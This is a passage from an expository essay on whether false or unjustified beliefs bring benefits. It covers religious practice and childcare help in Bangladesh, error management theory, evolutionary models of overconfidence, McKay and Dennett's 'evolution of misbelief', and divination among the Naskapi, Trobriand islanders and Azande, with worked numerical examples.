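Samore, Sosis and colleagues (2025), in *Religious parents receive more alloparental aid in rural Bangladesh*, studied 455 children of 305 couples in Matlab, an area of Muslim and Hindu villages. Each mother listed everyone besides the parents who had recently looked after or provided for the child, and reported how often they had done things such as cooking for the child, supervising it or buying it food. Both parents answered questions about their own religious practice.

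The researchers were testing the idea that ritual is a *costly signal*, an act that shows commitment because it demands too much to be worth faking. Ritual can bring help this way only if people see it. Anyone may notice a man at the mosque or temple, but usually only her household knows how often a woman prays at home. So public practice should bring help from everybody, and private practice only from the household.

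The results fit this in part. The more a mother practised at home, the more often helpers in her own household cared for the child, but helpers from outside the neighbourhood did so no more or less often. The more a father practised in public, the more often all kinds of helpers cared for the child. Both effects were small. A mother one standard deviation above average in private practice had 30 per cent better odds of more frequent help, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. A father one standard deviation above average in public practice had 22 per cent better odds. These estimates adjust for the parents' ages and schooling and the family's wealth.

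But a father's private practice and a mother's public practice made no detectable difference. Samore and colleagues suggest that local customs explain this, since men there spend more time in public and women do more of their worship at home. Their explanation is plausible, but they had made no firm prediction about which parent's practice would matter. Mothers who practised more at home also had about 15 per cent fewer helpers, against the researchers' expectations. And the survey was taken only once, so it can't rule out that parents pray more because they have more help.

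The study measures help, not births. Samore and colleagues think help from fellow believers may explain why children in large religious families lose out less than children in large families usually do. The study also measures practice more than belief. Every Muslim father in the survey said religion was very important to how he saw himself, so the researchers had to drop that question. They compared believers who prayed more with believers who prayed less, and the neighbours responded to what they could see.

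An unbeliever who went to the mosque every day might therefore get the same help. He would probably tire of it, since a costly signal is meant to be hard to fake, so belief may matter because it makes the practice bearable. Neighbours without religious belief would need another way to show that they were reliable. They could look after one another's children, which takes a lot of time and is useful in itself.

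### Children who leave

Larger families don't make a religion grow if enough of the children leave it. Worldwide, Christians had one more child per woman than people with no religion, yet their share of the population fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2020. For every 100 adults under 55 who were raised Christian, 17.1 had left and 5.5 others had joined.

As a simple case, suppose religious couples have 2.5 children and secular couples 1.6, everyone marries within their own group, and all the children survive. Suppose also that some children of religious parents become secular, but no children of secular parents become religious. The religious share of the population then settles at a level that depends on what fraction of religious parents' children become secular.

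| Children of religious parents who leave | Religious share in the long run | Change in total population per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +25% |
| 10% | 72% | +12.5% |
| 20% | 44% | 0 |
| 30% | 17% | –12.5% |
| 40% | 0% | –20% |

If 20 per cent of children from religious families leave religion, the society keeps a steady size with a secular majority. For every 100 religious people there are 125 secular ones, of whom 100 had secular parents and 25 left religious families. If more than 36 per cent leave, the religious families' extra children no longer make up for the losses, and the religious share of the population shrinks to zero.

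Some real losses are larger than that. *Spiritual and religious beliefs and behaviour* compares parents in a long-running British study with their children, who were 27 or 28 in 2019–20. About 27 per cent of the mothers and 40 per cent of their partners said they had no religion, compared with 65 per cent of the children. If every generation lost people at that rate, religious couples would need nearly four children each to keep up their numbers.

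Robert Rowthorn, an economist at Cambridge, published a more elaborate model in 2011 that included genes. He started from a survey of 82 nations between 1981 and 2004. According to Religion News Service, people who attended services more than once a week had 2.5 children on average, while those who never attended had fewer than 1.7. Rowthorn then assumed a gene that makes people more inclined to religion. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* explains that believers in his model marry only believers, and that people with and without the gene have separate rates of switching.

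People who carry the gene are more likely to be in the religious group, where families are large, so the gene becomes more common in each generation. People who leave the group take the gene with them. Neatorama's *Quick* (2011) reports that the gene eventually predominates even when many people defect, although a large part of the population may remain secular.

Rowthorn assumes the gene exists, and his result requires believers to keep having larger families for many generations. Culture can change much faster, as the British parents and children show. Even if Rowthorn is right, his model suggests only that a mixed society would keep producing people inclined to believe, not that people need religion to survive.

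A village that had given up religion entirely would have no religious families to make up its shortfall in births. At 1.6 children per couple, about half a child below replacement, it would lose a fifth of its people each generation. But its members could see this in the register of births and respond without believing anything false. They would face a collective-action problem like the soldiers', because each couple pays for its own children and the whole village later depends on them. The problem is milder, though, since many people want children anyway, and the village could share the cost by paying for nurseries or for houses for young families.

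## Overconfidence and other useful errors

Kidd argued that whole societies need beliefs that reason can't support. Philosophers and evolutionary psychologists have asked whether natural selection has given individuals some false beliefs because those beliefs are useful. If it has, a person who believed only what the evidence supports would be at a disadvantage even in a society that kept all its customs.

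In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the usual presumption that true beliefs are the useful ones. People act on their beliefs, so a hunter who knows where the deer are will eat better than one who is wrong, and natural selection should favour minds that get such things right.

Stephen Stich attacked this presumption in 1990, arguing that "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success." In one of his examples, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had wrongly believed that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Stich admits that such freak cases prove little, because selection acts on what happens regularly. His better example is an animal that eats many kinds of food. If it mistakes a safe berry for a poisonous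 one, it loses a little food, but if it makes the opposite mistake, it may die. A suspicious animal could therefore outlive one that makes fewer mistakes overall.

### False alarms

The psychologists Martie Haselton, David Buss and Daniel Nettle developed this idea into *error management theory*, which holds that selection favours a bias toward the less harmful of two possible mistakes. In one of their examples, a walker sees the grass move and must decide whether to make a detour in case there is a snake.

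Let F be the loss from a false alarm, which is the time she wastes on a detour when there is no snake. Let M be the loss from a miss, which is how much worse a bite is than a detour. If the probability of a snake is p, the detour has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and walking on has an expected loss of p × M. She should make the detour when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently, when p is larger than F/(F + M). De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, derives the same threshold from the losses involved in crossing and avoiding the grass.

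If F, the loss from a needless detour, is 1 and M, the loss from a snakebite, is 100, a detour is worthwhile when the chance of a snake exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If two in every hundred rustlings are snakes, a walker who always makes the detour loses 98 on needless detours, while one who never does loses 200 to bites. Always making the detour is the better policy, even though the walker is wrong 98 times out of 100. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety, which do little harm compared with the disasters they can prevent.

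But the cautious walker doesn't need to believe anything false. She can know that the chance of a snake is 2 per cent and make the detour because that is above the 1 per cent at which a detour becomes worthwhile. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) illustrates this with a bet that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise costs $1. Anyone who knows the odds should accept it, because it is worth about $99 on average, even though nearly everyone who accepts will lose a dollar. Similarly, McKay and Dennett observe that people look before crossing an empty road because there might be a car, not because they think there is one.

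This is a problem for claims that some common biases are evolved false beliefs. Haselton and Buss argue, for example, that men overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed chance to have children was a greater reproductive loss for their ancestors than a rejection. A man who thought it worth asking, without overestimating the woman's interest, would behave in much the same way.

Exaggerating the danger would harm a walker who already weighs the risk of a bite against the trouble of a detour. Suppose that only two rustlings in a thousand are snakes, but she believes that twenty are. She makes the detour every time, and 998 of her detours are wasted, when the two bites she would have suffered by walking on were only as bad as 200 detours. The exaggeration could help a simpler creature that acted only on what it thought more likely than not, since it would avoid a 2 per cent chance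 of a snake only if it believed the chance was above 50 per cent. Ideal reasoners would therefore jump at sticks about as often as a well-adapted animal does, but they would know that most of the things they jumped at were sticks.

Efferson and colleagues found that when one kind of mistake cost more than the other, people in their experiment made more of the less costly kind, as the rule predicts. They also tried to trigger a suspected inborn bias toward seeing hidden agents, but this had no detectable effect on people's choices. The bias may still exist, since the trigger may have been too weak.

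Selection can also sharpen a creature's eyesight instead of making it more cautious. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* presents a model in which the best degree of bias depends on the difference in harm between the two mistakes, while the best investment in telling snakes from sticks depends on their combined harm. Selection therefore favors accurate sight when both mistakes are very harmful. Nesse adds that with better information the body could give fewer false alarms and be just as safe.

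An ideal reasoner may still end up with a false belief about snakes. De Lara considers a walker who can cross the grass or take a detour, and who can learn how common snakes are only by crossing. If she starts crossing, her best strategy is to continue at least until she is bitten, and if she then switches to the detour, she never goes back. When bites are rare, her estimate of the danger when she switches is too high, and she never corrects it because the information isn't worth the risk. Her belief is reasonable given her experience. A village of such walkers could do better by pooling their information, since most of them would have crossed safely many times.

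Living in a group also changes how readily each person should run from a possible threat. Suppose each person has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and everybody runs as soon as one person does. Someone alone runs needlessly 5 per cent of the time, but a crowd of 100 does so more than 99 per cent of the time. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* reports the same effect in a more careful model, where people in large groups do best to avoid strong biases because these keep setting off false cascades.

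### When overconfidence wins

Unlike a snake, a rival may respond to what a person believes about herself. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, model two rivals who want the same resource. Each knows their own strength but misjudges the other's by a fixed amount, equally likely to be too high or too low. Each claims the resource if they think they are stronger. If only one claims it, they get it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes it. An overconfident rival adds something to their own strength before comparing it with the other's.

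Suppose the resource is worth 4 and each side loses 2 if they fight. Anna's strength is 11 and Ben's is 10, but Ben is overconfident and thinks his is 12. Each of them overestimates or underestimates the other's strength by 2, and the four combinations of these errors are equally likely.

| What they see | Anna's gain if she rates herself correctly | Anna's gain if she overrates herself by 2 |
|---|---|---|
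| She sees Ben as 8, he sees her as 9 | 2 (they fight and she wins) | 2 (they fight and she wins) |
| She sees Ben as 8, he sees her as 13 | 4 (only she claims) | 4 (only she claims) |
| She sees Ben as 12, he sees her as 9 | 0 (only Ben claims) | 2 (they fight and she wins) |
| She sees Ben as 12, he sees her as 13 | 0 (nobody claims) | 4 (only she claims) |
| Average | 1.5 | 3 |

Overconfidence doubles Anna's gain because it stops her from leaving things to a rival she could have beaten. It hurts her when the rival is much stronger. If Ben's strength were 14, an accurate Anna would never claim, while an overconfident one would claim half the time, lose every fight, and average –1.

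The balance depends on how valuable the resource is. In Johnson and Fowler's simple model, overconfidence takes over the population when the resource is worth more than one and a half times the harm from a fight, and underconfidence can take over when it is worth less than a third of that harm. In between, the two can coexist, or accurate people can persist if misjudgements are small. If misjudgements follow a bell curve instead, the dividing line is a ratio of about 0.7, and accuracy is best only at exactly that point. The line drops to about 0.45 if fighting harms winners only a fifth as much as losers. The result also requires uncertainty, because if everyone could see who was stronger, the weaker would always give way and nobody would gain by overrating themselves.

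In this model, overconfidence can spread even though it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose the gap between two rivals varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the same size as their misjudgements, and that the resource is still worth 4 and a fight still takes 2 from each rival. On Johnson and Fowler's assumptions, each person in an accurate population gains about 1.32 per encounter. One overconfident newcomer among them gains about 1.69, so overconfidence spreads. Once everybody is overconfident, each gains only about 1.05, because rivals now fight in 48 per cent of encounters instead of 17 per cent. A person who went back to judging themselves accurately would gain even less, about 0.67, so nobody benefits from changing alone.

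The model doesn't show that a rational society would lose out to overconfident invaders, because the accurate people in it follow a crude rule, claiming when they think they are stronger and ignoring what is at stake. Suppose Anna knows how large her misjudgements are, and Ben looks like a 12. He is really a 10 or a 14, which she can treat as about equally likely. If he is a 10, she will win any fight, and he will claim only half the time, so she can expect 3. If he is a 14, he will claim and she will lose 2. The average is 0.5, so she should claim, even though she doesn't think she is stronger. In general, the average is half the value of the resource minus three-quarters of the cost of a fight. This is positive when the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost, which is also the threshold at which overconfidence takes over.

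Johnson and Fowler note that overconfident people behave as if they had worked out the expected payoff. They suggest that selection may have favoured the bias because it is quicker and easier than the calculation. Ideal reasoners would therefore not hold the belief, but they would still behave the same way, including the extra fighting. They would have a reason to stop, because drawing lots for each resource would gain them 2 each on average, provided that someone could make the losers accept the result.

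In Johnson and Fowler's model, nobody can see how confident a rival is. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study what happens when people can see one another's biases and respond to them. If two carts approach a narrow bridge from opposite sides, and one driver is known to be certain that everybody gives way to him, an ideal reasoner driving the other cart will give way. Heller and Winter show that every game of the kind they study has a stable outcome like this, in which one player stubbornly holds a fixed belief and the other reasons accurately. The stubborn belief works like a threat backed by passion, but two stubborn drivers would crash.

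Shared optimism can help both sides in the model. When each person's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, as when two neighbours build a dam, each tends to overestimate the other's effort and so works harder. Both end up better off than in the worst outcome possible with accurate beliefs. Neighbours who judged each other accurately could also reach a good outcome, but they would have to agree on it and trust each other to keep to it.

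### McKay and Dennett's tests

McKay and Dennett asked whether any false belief is useful in its own right, and they set four demanding conditions. The belief must come from a mind that is working normally. It must have helped people regularly in the evolutionary past, not just occasionally by luck. People must really believe it, not merely act cautiously. And the false belief itself must help, rather than being a drawback of a system that helps in other ways. A smoke detector that gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but a detector that did neither would be better still, so the false alarms themselves are not useful.

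They compare such a belief to an imaginary alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast during the night to give its owner extra time. Once the owner notices, she allows for the ten minutes and the trick stops working. A useful false belief likewise stops working if the believer's experience exposes it.

Most candidates fail at least one condition. Someone who trembles on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon doesn't believe she will fall. Delusions usually come from damage to the brain, though some may be comforting. A musician paralysed in a car accident came to believe that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had broken off contact and started another relationship. The delusion seems to have protected him from despair, but this is a single case, he also had a head injury, and a belief that makes someone happier doesn't necessarily help them leave descendants.

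The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others without giving themselves away. But someone who believes his own lie about where food is can't find it himself. McKay had strangers meet briefly and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with one another, in which each could choose one partner to double the stakes with. Players were less likely to choose people who scored high on a test of self-deception.

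Placebos fail as an example of evolved false belief for a different reason. Fake medicine can relieve real pain, but the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that the body holds back some of its resource-intensive defences until it has signs that help has arrived. Those signs were usually reliable in the past, so on this account a sugar pill exploits a system that evolved to respond to true beliefs, much as saccharin exploits a taste for sugar. McKay and Dennett also judged the evidence about belief in punishing gods too weak at the time to count it as an example.

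That left only *positive illusions*: flattering views of oneself, exaggerated ideas of one's control over events, and undue optimism. These are common. In one study that McKay and Dennett cite, 95 per cent of people rated their partners above average in intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. In another, 86 per cent of parents thought that their children had more good qualities than the average child. Parents with more flattering views of their children were more satisfied with being parents. McKay and Dennett think such illusions may help couples stay together and care for their children.

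Their strongest evidence comes from a late-1980s study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two-thirds of them died before the study ended. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms, time since diagnosis and how healthy the men felt. One possible mechanism is that hopeful people have weaker responses to stress, and long-lasting stress damages the body. But the study was observational, so some men may have accepted death because they could tell, in ways the researchers didn't measure, that they were dying faster.

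### Replies and later evidence

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article alongside replies from other researchers. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) divide many of their critics into two camps. Some saw no convincing evidence that any false belief is adaptive, while others thought the evidence so plentiful that McKay and Dennett shouldn't have started by presuming otherwise.

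Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, argue for the second view but also attack the evidence for positive illusions. Most drivers think they are better than average, and most may be right, because a small number of drivers cause the vast majority of accidents. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one, and nine out of ten are better than average. This argument applies only where a few people are very bad at something. Cokely and Feltz also think McKay and Dennett overestimate how hard their conditions are to meet. Anxious people tend to see the world as dangerous and others don't, so at least one group is mistaken, yet both outlooks may suit the people who hold them.

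In another reply in the same issue, Joseph Bulbulia and Richard Sosis treat some positive illusions as goals that look like beliefs. When a couple say they will always stay together, they are making a poor prediction given divorce rates, but saying it may help make it true. On this view, they are stating what they intend to do, and they could sincerely promise it while knowing the odds.

Later research supports part of the case. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner et al., 2019) pooled 299 samples, with about 127,000 people. People who overrated themselves tended to be more satisfied with their lives and less depressed, and the advantage also appeared in studies that followed people over time. New acquaintances thought well of them, but people who had known them longer did not. These findings concern well-being and popularity, so they don't show that overrating oneself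 lengthens lives or produces more children.

If positive illusions do help, they are harder for an ideal reasoner to replace than the snake-avoider's exaggerated fears. Kelly's athlete, who has no grounds for the optimism that would help her, faces the same problem. McKay and Dennett describe a possible solution, though they don't quite recommend it. If the benefit comes from keeping the body's stress response low, only the systems that control stress need to respond as if the outlook were good. Evolution works with whatever is available, and it may have influenced those systems by giving the whole person false beliefs. A being built differently could know its prognosis and stay calm, and an ordinary patient might get some of the same effect from company or rest.

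Many hopeful beliefs are not clearly false. McKay and Dennett discuss the psychologist Carol Dweck's finding that students worked harder and got better grades when they learned to think of intelligence as something that can grow. The effect doesn't depend on whether the idea is true. An ideal reasoner could use it by noticing that students who expect effort to help try harder, which gives them some grounds for the expectation.

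In their reply, McKay and Dennett concede that religious beliefs may turn out to be another kind of useful false belief, shaped by culture. But they doubt that people can keep relying on such beliefs. They think it is "probably too late in the day to opt for blissful ignorance," because scepticism is now so common and people keep examining their own myths.

### Optimists in a long exchange

*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which optimism is an advantage because it keeps a profitable exchange going. The model uses the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. Whoever stops takes four-fifths of a sum of money, and the sum doubles with every pass. With six turns, the payoffs are as follows.

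| Game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops on turn 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second player stops on turn 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First player stops on turn 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Second player stops on turn 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| First player stops on turn 5 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| Second player stops on turn 6 | 3.20 | 12.80 |
| Nobody stops | 25.60 | 6.40 |

On turn 6, a selfish second player stops, because 12.80 is more than 6.40. The first player can foresee this and stops on turn 5, the second player can foresee that and stops on turn 4, and so on. If both players are selfish and reason this way, and each knows the other does, the first player stops on turn 1 and gets 0.40, while the second gets 0.10. In experiments, people rarely stop on the first turn.

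Saponara and colleagues simulated 100 players who tended to copy those who did better. Some always stopped at the first opportunity, and some went for their own largest payoff without thinking about the other player. The rest thought one or more steps ahead but sometimes made mistakes, which were random in some players and biased toward stopping later or earlier in others. When payoffs strongly influenced copying, the players biased toward stopping later became the most common type. At an error rate of about 19 per cent, which best fitted one set of experiments, they took over completely. The players who always stopped at once practically disappeared.

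The result depends on the length of the game and on players making mistakes. The optimistic players had no real advantage with only four turns, and with eight they did well over a wider range of error rates. When mistakes were too frequent, any reasoning did more harm than good, and players who didn't think ahead took over.

Saponara and colleagues call stopping at once the rational strategy, but it is rational only against someone who will stop at the next opportunity. A first player who knows that her partner means to pass until turn 6 should stop on turn 5 and take 6.40, instead of the 0.40 she would get by stopping at once. Players using the strategy that died out had a fixed and mistaken view of the other players, so they lacked accurate beliefs as well as optimism. An ideal reasoner would have watched how the others played and adjusted.

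The bias would have trouble becoming established among ideal reasoners who were selfish and knew it. An optimist who passed on turn 1 would get 0.20 when the other player stopped, half of what she could have had by stopping herself. Such a society would be stuck with tiny gains unless it had enforceable contracts. Clear-sighted humans would need only moderate concern for one another to avoid this. On turn 6, the second player can give up 6.40 to bring the first player an extra 22.40. He will do so if he cares about her at least 29 per cent as much as he cares about himself, and if she knows this, both will pass to the end.

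### Choosing whom to ask

The most recent case concerns *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing beliefs. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance that energy prices will rise or that they will fall, and can choose which newspaper to consult. Newspapers lean different ways, and each gives a yes or no answer that is only partly reliable. After reading, she revises her belief exactly as the laws of probability require. Her only problem is to choose the newspaper that gives her the smallest chance of reaching the wrong answer.

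If she thinks the two claims equally likely, she should choose a neutral newspaper. The more she favours one claim, the further towards that side her newspaper should lean. Despite this apparent bias, she changes her mind readily. With Brody and colleagues' illustrative values, a reader who is 70 per cent confident moves to about 77 per cent if the newspaper agrees with her and about 23 per cent if it doesn't. She needs to remember only the latest answer, because her choice of newspaper already reflects everything she has learned. If she starts at 50 per cent, her risk of being wrong is about 31 per cent after one newspaper, 5 per cent after ten and 1 per cent after twenty.

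This bias would therefore survive among ideal reasoners, because it is the best way to search. But it is a bias in where to look, and people with confirmation bias in the everyday sense also dismiss contrary evidence when they find it. Brody and colleagues compare their reader with someone who has a single weak source and no choice, so part of the reader's advantage comes from being able to choose. They assume that the sources have no joint probability distribution, which means, among other things, that reading two newspapers in a different order can lead to a different conclusion. The result holds only under this assumption, which is also why they use mathematics from quantum theory, although they don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

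They also assume that newspapers make errors but never intend to mislead. If an editor on the reader's side sets out to deceive her, each false report makes her more confident and sends her back to newspapers like his. To detect the deception, she would have to check some of his reports against what happened to energy prices.

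## Hunters' divination and fishermen's magic

The Naskapi of Labrador and northern Quebec lived largely by hunting caribou. When they needed to know where to hunt, they took the shoulder blade of an animal they had eaten, cleaned it, and held it over hot coals until it cracked and scorched. Machinamenta's *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019), a blog post, quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who explains that the hunters held the bone in a prescribed position and read the marks as a kind of map. Unlike the newspapers that Brody and colleagues' reader can choose among, which are at least partly reliable, the bone could not have contained any information about caribou.

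In a 1935 account quoted in the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit's *Randomized Algorithms in “Primitive” Cultures*, the anthropologist Frank Speck described how the practitioner's imagination turned the marks on a burnt bone into rivers, lakes, camps and animals. A society that kept only what it could justify would probably drop this practice early, because the bone doesn't show where the caribou are. But in 1957 another anthropologist, Omar Khayyam Moore, argued that hunters might do better by following the bone precisely because it doesn't show where the caribou are.

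### Two valleys

Moore starts from the idea that hunters and animals respond to one another. If hunters have regular habits, animals can learn to anticipate them, and people find such habits very hard to avoid even when they try. The cracks in a bone have nothing to do with how earlier hunts went, so hunters who follow them will move less predictably.

Suppose a herd may be in valley A or valley B, and the hunters can visit only one. If they choose the right valley, their chance of success is 0.9 in A, where the ground is open, and 0.6 in B. If they choose the wrong one, they get nothing.

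| Hunters' plan | Success if herd is in A | Success if herd is in B | Success if herd has learned the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Always visit B | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Visit A half the time | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Visit A 40% of the time | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If the hunters visit A with probability p, their chance of success is 0.9 × p when the herd is in A and 0.6 × (1 − p) when it is in B. These chances are equal when p is 0.4, so the herd then gains nothing by moving. The hunters go less often to A, where hunting is easier, because each visit there is more dangerous for the herd and fewer visits are enough to make the two valleys equally risky.

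The randomised plan gives hunters a 36 per cent chance of success whatever the herd does, but never a better one. If the herd ignores the hunters and spends 70 per cent of its time in A because the grazing is better, hunters who always go to A succeed 63 per cent of the time. Those who randomise succeed more than two-fifths less often.

Even against a herd that learns, randomising is best only if the animals can predict the hunters at least as well as the hunters can predict them. If the caribou avoid whichever valley the hunters visited last, for example, hunters who notice this will alternate between the valleys, find the herd every time, and average 0.75.

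### Did the bone make hunters unpredictable?

Moore made his argument conditional on, among other things, caribou learning where hunters are likely to go. He pointed out that animals become wary when people hunt them too much. But a caribou that bolts at the smell of people is harder to kill wherever hunters go, and choosing places at random doesn't make it less wary. Later anthropologists also objected that caribou numbers do not rise and fall with human hunting. This weakens the idea of a contest between hunters and herd but doesn't refute it, since a herd could keep up its numbers by avoiding hunters.

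The cracks would also have to give suitable odds. If valley A takes up 70 per cent of the map on the bone and the marks fall evenly, the hunters will go to A 70 per cent of the time. A herd that has learned this will stay in B, where the hunters succeed only 18 per cent of the time, half of what the best plan guarantees. Shoulder blades also have much the same shape, so they may tend to crack in the same places, which would give the hunts a pattern.

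The bone might have helped in a simpler way, by sending hunters to places they had been neglecting. *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (Barrett and Doughty, 1999) reports that the hunters used it when caribou were scarce and the community was in danger. By then they had presumably tried their usual places. Suppose there are twelve valleys, and the hunters keep returning to three empty ones while the herd is in one of the others. They will never find it, but a bone that picks any of the twelve at random will find it one time in twelve. Someone who ruled out the three empty valleys and picked at random from the rest would find it one time in nine. This benefit does not depend on how the caribou behave, only on the hunters having kept searching the wrong places.

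Moore's critics also denied that the hunters randomised at all, arguing that people influence divination through their own choices, whether or not they mean to. Speck's account allows for this, since someone had to see a lake or a trail in the scorch marks. The ritual often began earlier, with a sweat bath and drumming to bring on a dream of caribou, and the hunters then used the bone to find the way to the herd in the dream. If they dreamed of places where they had recently done well, divination would lead them back to the same places. Among the neighbouring Mistassini Cree, a child carried the burnt bone from tent to tent so that everyone could interpret it before the diviner did, and their readings often agreed. They may have shared rules for reading the marks, which would leave the result random, or they may have shared an opinion about where the caribou were. Records of successive hunts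 would settle the question better than descriptions of the ritual.

Moore's theory also leaves much of the practice unexplained. In the Field Museum's catalogue record *shoulder blade*, James VanStone remarks that the Montagnais of Lake St John, close relatives of the Naskapi, consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as hunting. Being unpredictable gives no advantage against the weather. The Yi of southwest China burn a sheep's shoulder blade to find out whether the spirit that is making someone ill will accept a chicken.

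Even if Moore was right, hunters could get the benefit of divination without believing in it. They could put ten pebbles in a bag, mark four for valley A, and draw one before each hunt. The pebbles would give exactly the right odds, and hunters who found fresh tracks on the way could ignore the draw without fear of offending a spirit. Moore thought people need some randomising instrument, but his argument does not depend on their misunderstanding it.

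Belief may still make the result easier to accept. *Divination* (Hong, 2025) describes the anthropologist George Park's 1963 argument that using divination to choose where to build a house prevents quarrels. The choice may mean moving away from relatives, and divination makes it less personal. In the same way, a hungry camp can't easily blame the man who led an unsuccessful hunt if the bone determined which valley he hunted in. Drawing pebbles from a bag could also protect him from blame, provided that everyone had agreed to it. But someone who disliked the result would be more likely to ask for another try if it came from pebbles than if it came from a bone he believed in.

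### Magic on the open sea

The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski reported a link between danger and ritual among the Trobriand islanders, who live off the coast of New Guinea. They used magic for fishing on the open sea, where the catch was uncertain and men could drown, but not in a sheltered lagoon, where they could rely on a catch. In Hong's summary of Malinowski's theory, people know the limits of their knowledge and skill, and they turn to magic when fear and hope are strong because it preserves their confidence.

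The contrast between lagoon and sea fits this theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that the islanders thought magic might work and used it where it would help most. Suppose a fisherman believes there is one chance in ten that a spell will guarantee him a catch. In the lagoon, where he succeeds 95 per cent of the time without it, the spell adds, in his estimate, half a percentage point to his chance of a catch. At sea, where he succeeds half the time, it adds five points, and it might also keep him from drowning. He would save his spells for the sea even if they did not calm him. The Naskapi's use of the bone in hard times also fits both explanations.

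Better evidence would show that anxious people turn to ritual and that it calms them. During the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, many religious women in northern Israel recited psalms. Richard Sosis and the anthropologist W. Penn Handwerker found that, among women who stayed in the war zone, those who recited psalms were less anxious, but they found no such link among women who had moved away. This is roughly what Malinowski's theory predicts, since women who stayed could do nothing about the rockets. But the women chose whether to recite, so calmer women may have found it easier to keep it up.

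Laboratory experiments can control for such differences. In one, people who expected to give a speech cleaned an object with more repetitive movements than people who did not. Anxiety seems to prompt ritual-like behavior even without any doctrine. The experiment did not establish whether the movements calmed anyone.

How much a fisherman loses by not believing in magic depends on why its rituals are calming. If the calm comes from doing familiar things in a fixed order, he can have it without believing anything false. He might check his lines and paddles in the same order every morning, which would also help him spot a frayed line. Hong cites research suggesting that baseball players are especially fond of such routines because their games are uncertain. The fisherman could also sing with his crew, which might build trust, a separate benefit. But if the calm comes from believing that a spell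 holds back storms, he can't have it, and he may be safer without it, because a man who trusts the spell may go out in dangerous weather.

Ritual does not always calm people, either. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, the head of a village might respond to an illness or a death by sending a token from each woman to a diviner. The diviner kept every token except that of the woman he judged guilty of witchcraft. She could ask for a second diviner, but if he agreed with the first, her husband would send her back to her family and demand an end to the marriage. The procedure may have reassured the rest of the village, but it can hardly have reassured the women waiting for their tokens.

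### Do diviners' clients want the truth?

Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people practise divination mainly because they want accurate information and think it provides some. Many anthropologists have instead explained divination by side effects such as calming people, settling disputes or strengthening a king's authority. But generals in ancient Greece, for example, repeated their sacrifices several times before a battle. If the purpose had been to raise morale, they would have stopped at the first good omen.

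The Azande of central Africa checked their poison oracle's verdicts with a second test. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how they gave poison to a chicken and asked the oracle to kill it if, for example, a certain man had committed adultery. They then gave poison to a second chicken and asked the oracle to spare it if the first answer was true. The verdict counted only if one bird died and the other lived, which guarded against poison that was too strong or too weak.

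The check does what they wanted, but it can't make the oracle informative. Suppose the poison kills 70 per cent of chickens and the two birds' fates are independent. The probability of a guilty verdict, in which the first bird dies and the second lives, is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent. The probability of an innocent verdict, in which the first lives and the second dies, is also 21 per cent. The other 58 per cent of trials are void. The two verdicts are equally likely whatever the strength of the poison, so the Azande had found a way to make a fair coin out of an unfair one. It would have worked quite well for choosing between valleys, where it guarantees a success rate of 0.30, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether an accused man is guilty.

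Hong also argues that the side effects usually depend on belief. A general who reads good news in a sheep's liver can encourage his soldiers only if they think livers carry messages, and Hong asks readers to imagine a modern commander trying it. This supports the view that a society governed by reason would lose some benefits of its old beliefs and would have to find other ways to encourage soldiers, or go without.

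### How a useless practice lasts

If people want the truth, it is puzzling that they keep using methods that don't provide it. Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works. The average answer was 64 per cent, and 83 per cent gave a figure above 50 per cent. Only 9 per cent said it never works. But the villagers didn't trust all diviners equally. In interviews with 76 people from the Yi and the neighbouring Wa, 96 per cent said some diviners were better than others, and people compared consulting several of them to getting a second opinion from a doctor.

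Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation to see how such beliefs could last. Each simulated person starts with an estimate of how often a practice works and revises it after hearing about other people's results, watching what others do and trying the practice. They use the practice when this estimate, multiplied by the benefit of success, exceeds what they give up to use it. The practice succeeds 10 per cent of the time, which might be no better than chance. The next generation then learns from this one.

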